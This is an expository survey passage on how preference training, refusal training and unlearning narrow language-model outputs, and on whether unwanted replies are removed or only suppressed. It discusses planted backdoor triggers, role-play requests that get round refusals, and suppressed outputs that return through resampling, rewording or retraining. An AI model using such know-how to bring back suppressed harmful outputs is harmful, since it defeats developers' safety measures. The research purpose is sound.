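# When safety interventions narrow a model's outputs: telling removed failures from hidden ones

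## What safety training changes in a model's outputs

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and avoid dangerous, private or offensive material. This further training changes which replies the model produces and often reduces their variety. The narrowing is easy to observe, but it is hard to tell whether the model can still produce a harmful reply that has stopped appearing. The reply may only have become improbable, in which case a reworded prompt, a few hundred more tries or a little more training can bring it back.

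This section covers four kinds of intervention. Preference training shifts a model towards the kinds of reply that human raters, or another model standing in for them, preferred. Refusal training teaches it to decline certain requests. Unlearning is meant to erase particular material (the forget set) from a finished model while leaving other material (the retain set) intact. Developers attempt it because retraining a model with billions of parameters on a cleaned corpus is computationally infeasible (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*). Adversarial defences are meant to keep the safe behaviour in place when somebody writes a prompt to defeat it, for example by hiding a forbidden request inside a role-play.

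### Output distributions and decoding

The probabilities a model assigns to all the replies it could give to one prompt make up its output distribution. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ of $m$ tokens, the probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) represents a model's possible outputs as a tree in which every branch is a possible next token. Two models with the same vocabulary share the same tree and differ only in how much probability they assign to each branch. Helpful answers, refusals and gibberish are all in the tree. The function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities never returns exactly zero, so ordinary training can make a branch very unlikely but cannot remove it. A test that required an unwanted output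 to have zero probability would therefore fail every model, including one that had never seen such material.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) note in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* that a model's possible replies soon outnumber the atoms in the observable universe, so evaluators can't write down the whole distribution of replies and have to learn about it by drawing from it. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so it yields one fixed reply per prompt. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so one prompt can yield many replies.

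Two settings control how each token is drawn. Temperature divides the raw scores by a number $t$ before they become probabilities. Values below 1 concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, and values above 1 spread it more evenly. Top-p sampling keeps the smallet set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling because tens of thousands of improbable tokens, each negligible alone, were together drawn often enough to make the text incoherent.

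The same model can fail at very different rates under different decoding settings. Suppose the first token of a reply opens a refusal with probability 0.90, a vague answer with 0.09 and a forbidden answer with 0.01. Under greedy decoding, the model always refuses. Sampling at temperature 1 gives the forbidden opening about once in a hundred tries, at temperature 0.5 about once in eight thousand, and at temperature 2 about once in thirteen. With top-p at 0.95 and temperature 1, it never appears, because the two more likely openings already account for 0.99 of the probability. A report that a failure "never occurs" therefore applies only to the model with the decoding settings tested, which is why Scholten and colleagues, and later Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, object to unlearning tests that rely on greedy replies. Comparisons of diversity need matched settings for the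 same reason. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 replies per prompt from every model at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, even though the recommended temperature for the base model, which had not been trained for chat, was 1.

### Measures of diversity

Output diversity is how much sampled replies to the same prompt differ, in wording or in meaning. The field has no agreed number for it. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, collected 21 measures of one type alone, and found identical calculations under different names and different calculations under the same name. Five measures are enough to follow most of the work on safety training:

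- Distinct n-grams: the number of different runs of one, two or more words across the replies, usually adjusted for length. More of them means more varied wording.
- Mean embedding distance: a second network turns each reply into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that replies with similar meanings lie close together. The measure is the average distance over all pairs, and zero means that the replies coincide in meaning.
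- Vendi score: the effective number of different replies. According to *The Vendi Score* (2022), a sample with a score of $m$ is as diverse as $m$ completely dissimilar items. The calculation takes the table of similarities between replies, scales it, finds its eigenvalues and raises $e$ to the power of their entropy.
- Semantic clusters: the number of groups left after putting together all replies that mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in one group when each entails the other. Semantic entropy, computed over those groups, also reflects how evenly the replies fall among them.
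- Token entropy: how evenly a model spreads its probability over the next token, averaged along the reply. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, use the same name for repetition inside one finished reply, on a scale where a single repeated token scores 0 and a reply without repeats scores 1.

Training can make a model's wording more varied while making its meaning less varied. Karouzos and colleagues found this in one version of the open model Olmo 3 when it wrote stories. After training, its n-gram score, which measures variety in wording, rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance, which measures variety in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An evaluator who used only the n-gram score would have reported that the stories had become more diverse.

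Measures of meaning also make errors. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) asked people whether pairs of replies differed in a way that mattered, and compared the majority judgment with automatic scores. Across all tasks, the correlation with people's judgments was 0.63 for vocabulary scores and 0.78 for embedding scores. On questions with one correct answer, which many unlearning tests use, the correlations fell to 0.25 and 0.43, though each task type had only 15 pairs. Clustering can also fail. Farquhar and colleagues report a case where their method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate clusters, and so measured uncertainty about a date on which the replies agreed.

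Su and colleagues explain part of the disagreement by splitting diversity into variety (how many kinds of item there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread across the kinds) and disparity (how different the kinds are from each other). Counting clusters measures only variety. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular embedding measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three. But their tests used collections of 10,000 items, and safety evaluations often draw ten or twenty replies, so the ranking may not hold for them.

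### What the absence of a failure can mean

A failure is removed if the model no longer has the capability or tendency behind it and behaves like a model that never did. It is suppressed if it is rare or absent in ordinary outputs but what produces it remains in the model. Shankar and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between "true forgetting" and "behavioral suppression", with a middle level where internal traces are weaker but still present. None of the unlearning methods they review achieves true forgetting in the strict sense. *Position* (2026), a position paper on the overuse of the word "unlearning", uses "suppression" differently, applying it to any method that lowers the likelihood of target outputs and calling it "an output-distribution intervention, not a deletion criterion".

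A third possibility is that the failure is absent because the model is broken and no longer gives coherent replies to the prompts concerned. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) shows a model repeating the word "always" after gradient ascent, a method that runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set. The reply has no overlap with the forbidden answer, so it counts as perfect forgetting, but the model gives the same kind of reply to questions it should still answer. Scores can miss milder damage altogether. Yuan and colleagues show a model that correctly places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, then repeats "work work work", and still gets full marks because its reply contains the right answer. Repetition alone does not prove damage, however, because Holtzman and colleagues got endless loops from an intact GPT-2 by searching for the most probable continuation.

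A conditional failure appears only when the prompt contains certain cues. The deliberate version is a backdoor, where an attacker plants examples in the training data so that a chosen trigger phrase sets off a harmful reply. Conditional failures can also be accidental. For example, a model might decline a direct request but comply when the same request is written as dialogue for a play. That failure would also be suppressed, since "suppressed" describes what remains in the model and "conditional" describes what brings it out.

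Some researchers doubt that removal is the right goal. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that users and owners care about what the deployed model produces, not whether it resembles a model trained without the data. On that view, suppression is good enough if it holds. The practical disagreement is then over which attacks it must withstand. A company that serves a model through a chat window faces a smaller range of attacks than one that publishes the weights, which anyone can retrain.

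### Ten answers from four models

This example is entirely invented. The novelist Ilse Marrant appears only in a training set, which gives her birthplace as Ostend. An evaluator asks four models where she was born and samples ten replies from each. The last column shows the Vendi score, treating replies with the same meaning as identical and all others as completely different.

| Model | Ten sampled replies | Naming Ostend | Semantic clusters | Effective number |
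|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ostend (9), Bruges (1) | 9 | 2 | 1.38 |
| Trained to refuse | "I can't discuss this person" (6), "Sorry, I can't help with that" (4) | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Repeats a single token | "the the the the" (10) | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Never learned the fact | Ghent (3), Bruges (2), Antwerp (2), Liège (1), Namur (1), Ostend (1) | 1 | 6 | 5.45 |

The model that never learned the fact gives by far the most diverse replies. Of the 45 possible pairs of its replies, 40 disagree, compared with 9 for the original model. It names Ostend once, by luck. The two models that never name Ostend each give replies that all mean the same thing. Readers cannot use the last three columns to tell a polite refusal from broken output, though they could by reading the replies. A model that tries to answer without knowing the fact therefore gives varied replies rather than uniformly failing to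 answer.

Real models behave much like this. Yuan and colleagues asked a model about fictional authors it had never trained on, and GPT-4o judged 74% of its answers to be hallucinations. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat three times about an obscure protein and got a different function each time.

There are exceptions. A model that has learned a common misconception will give the same wrong answer every time, and one that developers have trained to admit ignorance may always reply "I don't know" about an author who never appeared in its training data. Identical refusals are therefore compatible with removal, but they aren't evidence for it. A developer may also have good reason to want the refusals. Yuan and colleagues warn that confident guesses about a person who asked to be forgotten could themselves lead to litigation.

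### When sameness is the aim

Much safety work aims to make a model's replies more alike, and two frameworks from 2026 address when that is appropriate. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) places outputs on a line from homogeneous to heterogeneous and argues that neither end is good in itself, because the value of variation depends on the task's purpose. Answers to factual questions should converge, while creative work needs variety. Fair representation of social groups suffers when outputs converge on a majority default. In safety, the aim is robustness, meaning that the model keeps to its constraints however the user phrases the request, and Dhingra counts any departure from safe behaviour as a failure.

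One prompt can involve several of these aims. A model asked how to manage severe chronic pain should never vary on dangerous doses or drug interactions, but it should offer a range of treatments. A single diversity score for that prompt would combine variation the developer wants to eliminate with variation the patient needs. Dhingra's framework makes this conflict visible but includes no rule for resolving it.

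Rios-Sialer's framework is more formal and defines homogenisation relative to a chosen property. An evaluator scores every reply on that property from 0 to 1. The probability-weighted average of the scores is the model's default for the prompt, and homogenisation means that individual replies score closer to that default. Rios-Sialer uses toxicity as an example of desirable homogenisation. If half of a model's replies are fully toxic and half are harmless, the default is 0.5, though no single reply scores 0.5. Good safety training brings every reply's score to 0. A model whose every reply scored 1 would be just as uniform, so the evaluator has to check the default itself as well as how closely the replies cluster around it.

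The same calculation also detects uniformity that nobody asked for. Rios-Sialer had Claude 3.5 Haiku write roughly 200 short love stories about a nurse, and the average score for a same-sex couple was 0.000. A zero for toxicity and a zero for same-sex couples look the same on a diversity chart, so distinguishing them requires a judgement about the property being measured.

When answers can be marked right or wrong, researchers can partly calculate how much of a loss in diversity came from removing errors. Karouzos and colleagues measure diversity once over all replies and again over only the correct ones, so that variety lost because errors disappeared does not count as narrowing. On one coding benchmark, 38% of the fall in diversity remained when they counted only correct replies, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions.

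Researchers disagree about whether unlearning should narrow a model's outputs. Scholten and colleagues lower token entropy on forget-set questions so that fewer stray samples can leak the answer, and add an opposing term to preserve variety elsewhere. Reisizadeh and colleagues object to making a model more deterministic to stop leaks, and argue that good unlearning should preserve diversity while preventing the sensitive tokens from ever appearing. Lowering entropy makes leaks less likely on the questions it covers, provided the model settles on a safe reply. But it also makes the model less like one that never learned the answer, whose guesses would be scattered.

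## How preference training narrows outputs

Researchers can partly predict how preference training narrows a model's outputs, because much of the narrowing follows from the quantity that training maximises. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose the better of two replies to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model, a network that scores replies, on those choices. They then adjust the language model to earn a higher average reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same target but fits the language model to the pairs without a separate reward model.

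### The distribution that training aims at

For a single prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the starting model's probability of giving reply $y$, $\pi(y)$ the new model's probability, and $r(y)$ the reward. Training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new model from the starting one. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes it. Most papers call the starting model the "reference policy", which is easy to confuse with a reference model, meaning a comparison model that never acquired the failure. The starting model may well have the failure.

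Both sums run over the same replies, so they combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The terms $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, $Z$, gives a proper distribution, and $J$ then takes a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

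Since $\log Z$ does not depend on the new model, $J$ is highest when the remaining divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi = \pi^*$. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same derivation. Maximising reward under a KL penalty therefore means moving towards one fixed target, in which each reply's old probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled.

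The total $Z$ cancels when two replies are compared:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\; e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

### Small preferences become near-certainties

Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry assumption, under which the share $p$ of raters who prefer A to B determines the reward gap: $r(A) - r(B) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If 60% prefer A, the gap is $\log 1.5$, or about 0.405. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the model starts out equally likely to give A or B, training moves the odds to $e^{4.05}$, about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives A 98.3% of the time.

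Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the same result in another form. A reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the raters' preference for it, so a $\beta$ of 0.1 raises that preference to the tenth power. They say $\beta$ usually ranges from 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.1, a preference of 80% becomes 99.9999%, and at 0.01, even a 51% majority becomes 98.2%.

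Whether this amplification is a defect depends on why the raters disagreed. Slocum and colleagues object that the model over-represents majority opinion on contested questions and drops harmless variety, such as a choice between two synonyms. They also note that raters disagree on 37% of the pairs in a widely used preference dataset, and that much of this disagreement may be random error. Where it is, amplification works like a majority vote and corrects for mistaken labels. If 80% of raters preferred a safe reply and the rest misread the question, a developer would be happy for the model to give the safe reply 99.9999% of the time.

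Two replies with the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the starting model, whatever the value of $\beta$. So if training gives every correct answer a reward of 1, a correct method that the starting model rarely used never becomes more likely relative to one it used often, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. A rare reply can overtake a common one only if it has a higher reward. In their toy example, a reply with reward 1.0 starts out almost seven times rarer than a reply with reward 0.75, and becomes the more likely of the two once $\beta$ falls below 0.132.

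### Nothing reaches zero

Suppose the starting model gives a harmful reply 1% of the time, the reward for that reply is 1 lower than for any other, and $\beta$ is again 0.1. The odds of 1 to 99 shrink by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, which leaves a probability of roughly 4.6 in ten million. An evaluator would expect to sample about 2.2 million replies before seeing a harmful one, but a service that answers ten million such prompts would produce four or five.

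The multiplier $e^{r/\beta}$ is never zero, so any reply that was possible before training remains possible at the optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as a proof that the KL penalty prevents collapse onto a few outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same formula. With $\beta$ at 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better reply over the other by more than $10^{43}$. The two papers disagree only about whether it counts as collapse when every reply remains possible but most are too unlikely to appear in any practical number of samples.

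Under the formula, if ten harmful replies earn the same low reward, their probabilities all shrink by the same factor and so keep their original proportions. Raising their reward by the amount of the deficit would restore the original distribution exactly. A model that had never produced such replies would have no proportions to restore, so ideal preference training suppresses harmful replies rather than removing them, however rare they become.

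Attempts to restore lost variety can raise these small probabilities again. Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two parts, so developers can reward variety (with weight $\alpha$) separately from closeness to the starting model (with weight $\beta$). The new optimum is the old one raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$ and rescaled, which acts like a higher temperature applied to whole replies. In their tests, this produced more varied stories and less gibberish than ordinary temperature scaling. But in the example above, if we treat the failure and everything else as two replies, doubling $\alpha$ raises the failure's probability from one in 2.2 million to about one in 1,500.

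GX-Chen and colleagues avoid this by adjusting rewards only for replies above a quality threshold, so that all good replies end up equally likely. When the good replies all have the same reward, the adjustment doesn't make failures more likely.

### Where real training departs from the formula

RLHF updates the model using replies sampled from the model itself. If a failure occurs once in ten thousand replies to one kind of prompt, a run that samples a thousand of those replies will probably contain no example of it, so training can't penalize it. The real failure rate may therefore stop falling well above the rate in the formula.

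The type of penalty also matters. Some methods measure the divergence in the other direction, from the starting model to the new one. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is then $\beta\,\pi_0(y)/(\Lambda - r(y))$, where $\Lambda$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The same 1% failure, with the same deficit and the same $\beta$, then occurs about once in 1,100 outputs, roughly two thousand times more often than under the usual penalty.

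Other training runs have no KL penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argued that maximising reward alone unavoidably turns a language model into a degenerate distribution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also attributes collapse to the objective itself, rather than to the usual explanations of weak regularisation and too little exploration.

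The derivation also assumes that the network can represent any distribution. Suppose the reward is 1 for an acceptable reply and 0 for any other. As $\beta$ shrinks, the target becomes the starting model with its unacceptable replies taken out and the rest in their old proportions, which would be perfect safety training. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines what happens when the network can't reach that target and has to settle for something nearby. For two reachable models $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that give acceptable replies a fraction $v$ and $v'$ of the time, the first model's divergence from the target exceeds the second's by

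$$\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_0)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,(v - v')$$

As an invented example, suppose one model gives varied replies, 99% of them acceptable, and has a divergence of 1 from the starting model. Another gives the same acceptable reply every time and has a divergence of 10. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the varied model is closer to the target by 8. With $\beta$ at 0.001, the repetitive model is closer by 1, so training favours it. If the penalty is weak enough, training favours a gain of one percentage point in acceptability over almost any amount of variety. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction, and real networks may be able to reach better compromises.

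Finally, the formula treats each prompt separately, while a real network uses the same weights for all of them. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, used multiple-choice questions to train models towards one side of six cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. The favoured side also came to dominate on topics outside the training set and in free-form answers. The models became worse at arguing the other side when explicitly asked to, although the training had never penalised them for following such a request. This happened under supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies), RLHF and DPO.

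Dierking and colleagues briefly trained the final Llama-3.1 checkpoints to recognise which answer expressed which view, and the models' success at following either view on request rose from near zero to over 90%. The models mostly kept their trained default. Before this extra training, someone who tested them only by prompting might have concluded that the opposing view was gone. The recognition questions were worded similarly to the test prompts, which may account for some of the gain, and the researchers did not compare the results with a model that had never held the opposing view. Even so, such a fast recovery is much easier to explain if the ability had been suppressed rather than removed.

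### Measurements on thirteen checkpoints

Karouzos and colleagues give the most detailed account of where in training diversity disappears. They compared 13 checkpoints from Olmo 3's training, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths, stories and contested values. They usually used 500 prompts per task and 16 replies to each prompt.

The checkpoints come from three training lines that start from the same base model. Models in the Think line write out their reasoning before they answer. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models, and was followed by DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct line starts from Think's first checkpoint and continues with a broader mix of examples, then DPO and reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model,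 without supervised fine-tuning or DPO. The table shows changes in the average embedding distance between replies, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Base diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, almost all of the loss came before any preference training. DPO removed far more from Instruct, which still had variety to lose. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the breadth of the training data largely determines when the loss occurs, and that the same method can have a large or small effect depending on what came before. They base this on a comparison of two lines within one model family, and the lines differ in more than the number of sources. Instruct's first figure is also a net result, because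 Instruct started from Think's collapsed checkpoint and the broader examples restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity.

The replies lost much of their variety in meaning. Average embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct, and the effective number of different replies fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the effective number was 1.3 for 16 replies from Think. Variety in wording, measured by n-gram scores, mostly held steady or rose, as it did for the stories described earlier.

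RL-Zero's 93% suggests that training can avoid most narrowing, even without a KL penalty, where theory predicts collapse. Part of the explanation may be that most of these models had changed little from the base model. They answered 50 to 61% of GSM8K problems correctly at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. But one of the RL-Zero models, trained for longer on code, raised its first-attempt score on the coding benchmark HumanEval from 1.6% to 66.5%, and its replies there were slightly more varied than the base model's, which shows that a large gain in reliability does not always reduce diversity.

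### Removed errors and narrowing among correct answers

In the split that Karouzos and colleagues use, with $D_a$ for the embedding distance over all replies and $D_c$ for the distance over only the correct ones, genuine narrowing accounts for this share of the loss:

$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{trained}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{trained}}}$$

The shares vary widely by task:

| Task | Narrowing among correct replies |
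|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints) | 83% |
| Three maths benchmarks | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (programming functions) | under 10% |

The HumanEval figure is fragile because the base model's side of the comparison rests on a handful of problems, probably the easiest ones. The calculation needs at least two correct replies to the same prompt, and the base model found even one correct solution in 16 tries on only 14% of the 164 problems, or about 23. The result also depends on the measure, since Think's correct programs were more uniform in structure than the embedding distances suggested.

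The calculation shows that the remaining part, the vanished errors, stopped appearing among 16 replies, but not that training removed them. If all 16 replies to a prompt are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 17% at the 95% confidence level, and detecting rates far below that takes many more samples. The 16 replies also came from settings that cut off the least likely tokens.

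Other evidence suggests that training mostly changed how often correct answers appeared. The base model was right 56% of the time on GSM8K, but in 16 tries it produced at least one correct answer on 95% of the problems, about as often as the trained models. It could already solve most of the problems, and training made it do so more reliably. Wrong answers could likewise remain in a trained model's distribution at low probability.

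A more direct test switched off Think's written reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section. With the weights unchanged, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and by 32 on HumanEval, while embedding distances on maths and code stayed low or fell further. The low error rate had depended on the model reasoning first, and the low diversity of its outputs did not show this. However, removing the reasoning also removes a tool for finding the answer, so the new errors may be ordinary mistakes rather than old ones resurfacing.

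Karouzos and colleagues found that, on summaries of Reddit posts, switching off reasoning raised the distance between replies from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. This doesn't fit their claim that switching off reasoning never restored diversity, although the claim is better supported for maths and code.

Narrowing can also remove correct answers and leave the errors. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Think lost 79% of the base model's diversity, and first-attempt accuracy slipped from 10.0% to 8.6%. The share of questions with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts fell from 28.5% to 19.3%. Taking the most frequent of the 16 answers made the results worse because that answer was often the misconception.

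### Splitting safe from unsafe replies

The same split would work for safety if an evaluator sorted replies into safe and unsafe instead of correct and incorrect. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines validity as the total probability of all valid replies, and diversity as the effective number of valid replies the model uses, divided by the number that exist. Replacing "valid" with "safe" gives two figures, one for how often the model replies safely and one for how varied its safe replies are.

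For embedding distance the split is exact. If a fraction $u$ of replies is unsafe, the expected distance between two independent replies is

$$D = (1-u)^2 D_{ss} + 2u(1-u)\,D_{su} + u^2 D_{uu}$$

where $D_{ss}$ is the average distance between two safe replies, $D_{uu}$ between two unsafe ones, and $D_{su}$ between one of each. In an invented case, 30% of a base model's replies are unsafe, safe replies lie 0.30 apart, unsafe ones also 0.30, and mixed pairs 0.60. The overall distance is 0.426. One developer eliminates the unsafe replies from the sample and leaves the safe ones as varied as before, so the distance falls to 0.30 and none of the loss is narrowing among safe replies. Another also pushes the safe replies together until they lie 0.10 apart. The overall distance then falls by 0.326, and 0.20 of that, or 61%, is narrowing among safe replies.

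With this method, the developers could measure how much useful variety their training removed. They could not determine whether it also removed the unsafe replies, because both models have $u = 0$ in the sample and a reworded prompt might raise $u$ in either. The method also requires a reliable judge of what is safe and at least two safe replies per prompt from the base model, which may rarely produce them for the most dangerous requests. For some of those requests, the only safe reply is a refusal, so narrowing is the intended result.

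Banayeeanzade and colleagues also show why low diversity is poor evidence that the missing replies are gone. They found that language models' token probabilities had a sharp peak followed by a long tail, where many good continuations remained at very low probability, mixed with nonsense. Raising the temperature moved probability out of the peak, but much of it went to the nonsense. An evaluator who raises the temperature to look for suppressed failures may likewise collect mostly broken text.

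### When ten samples agree

Preference training can make agreement between samples useless as a sign that a model knows the answer, though evaluators often rely on it. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten replies to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions and grouped similar ones. On 40% of the questions, all ten replies fell into one cluster. For those questions, any uncertainty score based on disagreement is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. The score's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half, is therefore 0.500, the same as guessing.

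Token entropy still provided some information on the same questions, with an AUROC of 0.603. This signal is weak, but it shows that the model's probabilities can still reflect some uncertainty after its replies have stopped differing. Liu tracked token entropy through the training of one model, Zephyr, and found that its average after DPO was still 66% of the base model's.

The 40% figure depends heavily on how Liu grouped the replies. The method merged replies that shared enough pairs of adjacent characters, so it compared spelling more than meaning. Grouping them by embeddings instead gave 79%. On a subset of 200 questions, where the character method gave 28.5%, grouping by whether replies entailed each other gave only 6 to 9%. The figure also depends on reply length. The main runs capped replies at 40 tokens, and in a check on 50 questions, the single-cluster rate fell from 32% to 8% when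 the cap rose to 200. But the paper's summary gives 33.5% at 200 tokens for a larger set of questions, so the size of the length effect is unsettled.

The comparison between base and trained models is more reliable, since both went through the same procedure. For Qwen3-14B, the answers to 1.0% of questions formed a single cluster before post-training, compared with 28.5% after it. According to Karouzos and colleagues, taking a majority vote over 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's answers were nearly copies of each other. Similarly, if every sampled reply in a safety test is safe but the replies are near-copies, their agreement shows only that the distribution is concentrated, which would be equally true whether the failure had been removed or suppressed.

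### Models that keep or regain diversity

Some tuned models show little collapse. In the tests on 200 questions, Liu found a single-cluster rate of 1.0% for a chat-tuned Mistral-7B, the same as for the Qwen base model, and 0.5% for Tulu-3, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and further reinforcement learning. Tulu-3 averaged 9.31 clusters in ten replies, against 9.46 for its base model. Tulu-3 and Zephyr both used a $\beta$ of 0.1, but Zephyr's single-cluster rate was 4.0%, so the penalty alone does not determine the outcome. The two models also differed in their preference data and the rest of their training.

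Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) show in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that fine-tuning can raise diversity. They measure diversity by collision probability, the chance that two independent replies to the same prompt are the same. A softer version uses the average similarity between replies. The ratio $R$ is the model's value divided by the value for human data. An $R$ of 1 means they match, and 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do. They fine-tuned four small chat models on answers to three large social surveys and on human solutions to programming problems.

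On the surveys, three of the four models began with too little variety, at ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On the programs, the ratios began between 0.74 and 1.64, with some models more varied than humans and others less. With enough human examples, the ratios moved towards 1 from both directions. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap in collision probability is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model, so a model that learns the human distribution well must also have roughly the same diversity.

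This is compatible with the earlier results because supervised fine-tuning has a different target, the distribution of its examples. It therefore widens a narrow model's outputs when the examples come from thousands of survey respondents, and narrows a wide model's outputs when they come from two teacher models. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports a case of narrowing, in which outputs became less varied as the models fitted their post-training data better. Larger base models produced more diverse outputs than smaller ones, but post-training reversed the order.

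Even with unlimited data, preference training and supervised fine-tuning approach different output distributions. If 60% of people give answer A and 40% give B, supervised fine-tuning on their answers approaches a 60/40 split. Preference training on the same people's choices, with $\beta$ at 0.1 and equal starting odds, approaches 98/2, or an $R$ of about 1.9. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that more preference data would not close this gap. They also cite Robert Kirk and colleagues, who found that RLHF reduced diversity in summaries but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions.

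## How refusal training teaches a standard reply

Refusal training narrows a model's outputs mostly through its data, because developers pair thousands of different requests with nearly the same reply. In preference training, much of the narrowing comes from the objective.

The supervised version works as follows. Developers collect harmful requests and make them as varied as possible, since they can't predict how users will phrase one. They pair each request with a refusal that has to be direct, unambiguous and legally defensible, which leaves few ways to word it. The model then processes the request and the refusal together, but the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, counts only the refusal:

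$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $r$ is a refusal of $m$ tokens and $\theta$ is the network's weights. Training rewards the model only for predicting the refusal, so it learns when to refuse from the requests, which vary, and what to write from the refusals, which are repetitive. The formula has no term for the harmful answer, which becomes less likely only because the refusal becomes more likely.

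### How repetitive the refusals are

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, measured the repetition in three public safety datasets, using about 100,000 replies from each, and compared them with 100,000 ordinary instruction-following replies. These are the figures for the replies alone:

| Dataset | Token entropy | Distinct two-token runs | Distinct three-token runs |
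|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 9.18 | 4.8% | 40.8% |
| Tülu 3, safety part | 10.05 | 10.3% | 31.2% |
| WildGuardMix | 11.11 | 15.2% | 54.1% |
| Ordinary instructions | 12.05 | 20.5% | 71.6% |

Token entropy here describes a dataset, not a model, and is higher when the replies use the vocabulary more evenly. The paper's introduction gives average token entropy as roughly 9.2 and average two-token variety as roughly 4.8% over the three safety datasets, but those figures are for WildJailbreak alone. The actual averages are 10.1 and 10.1%, so the safety replies had about half the two-token variety of ordinary ones, rather than the quarter implied by the introduction.

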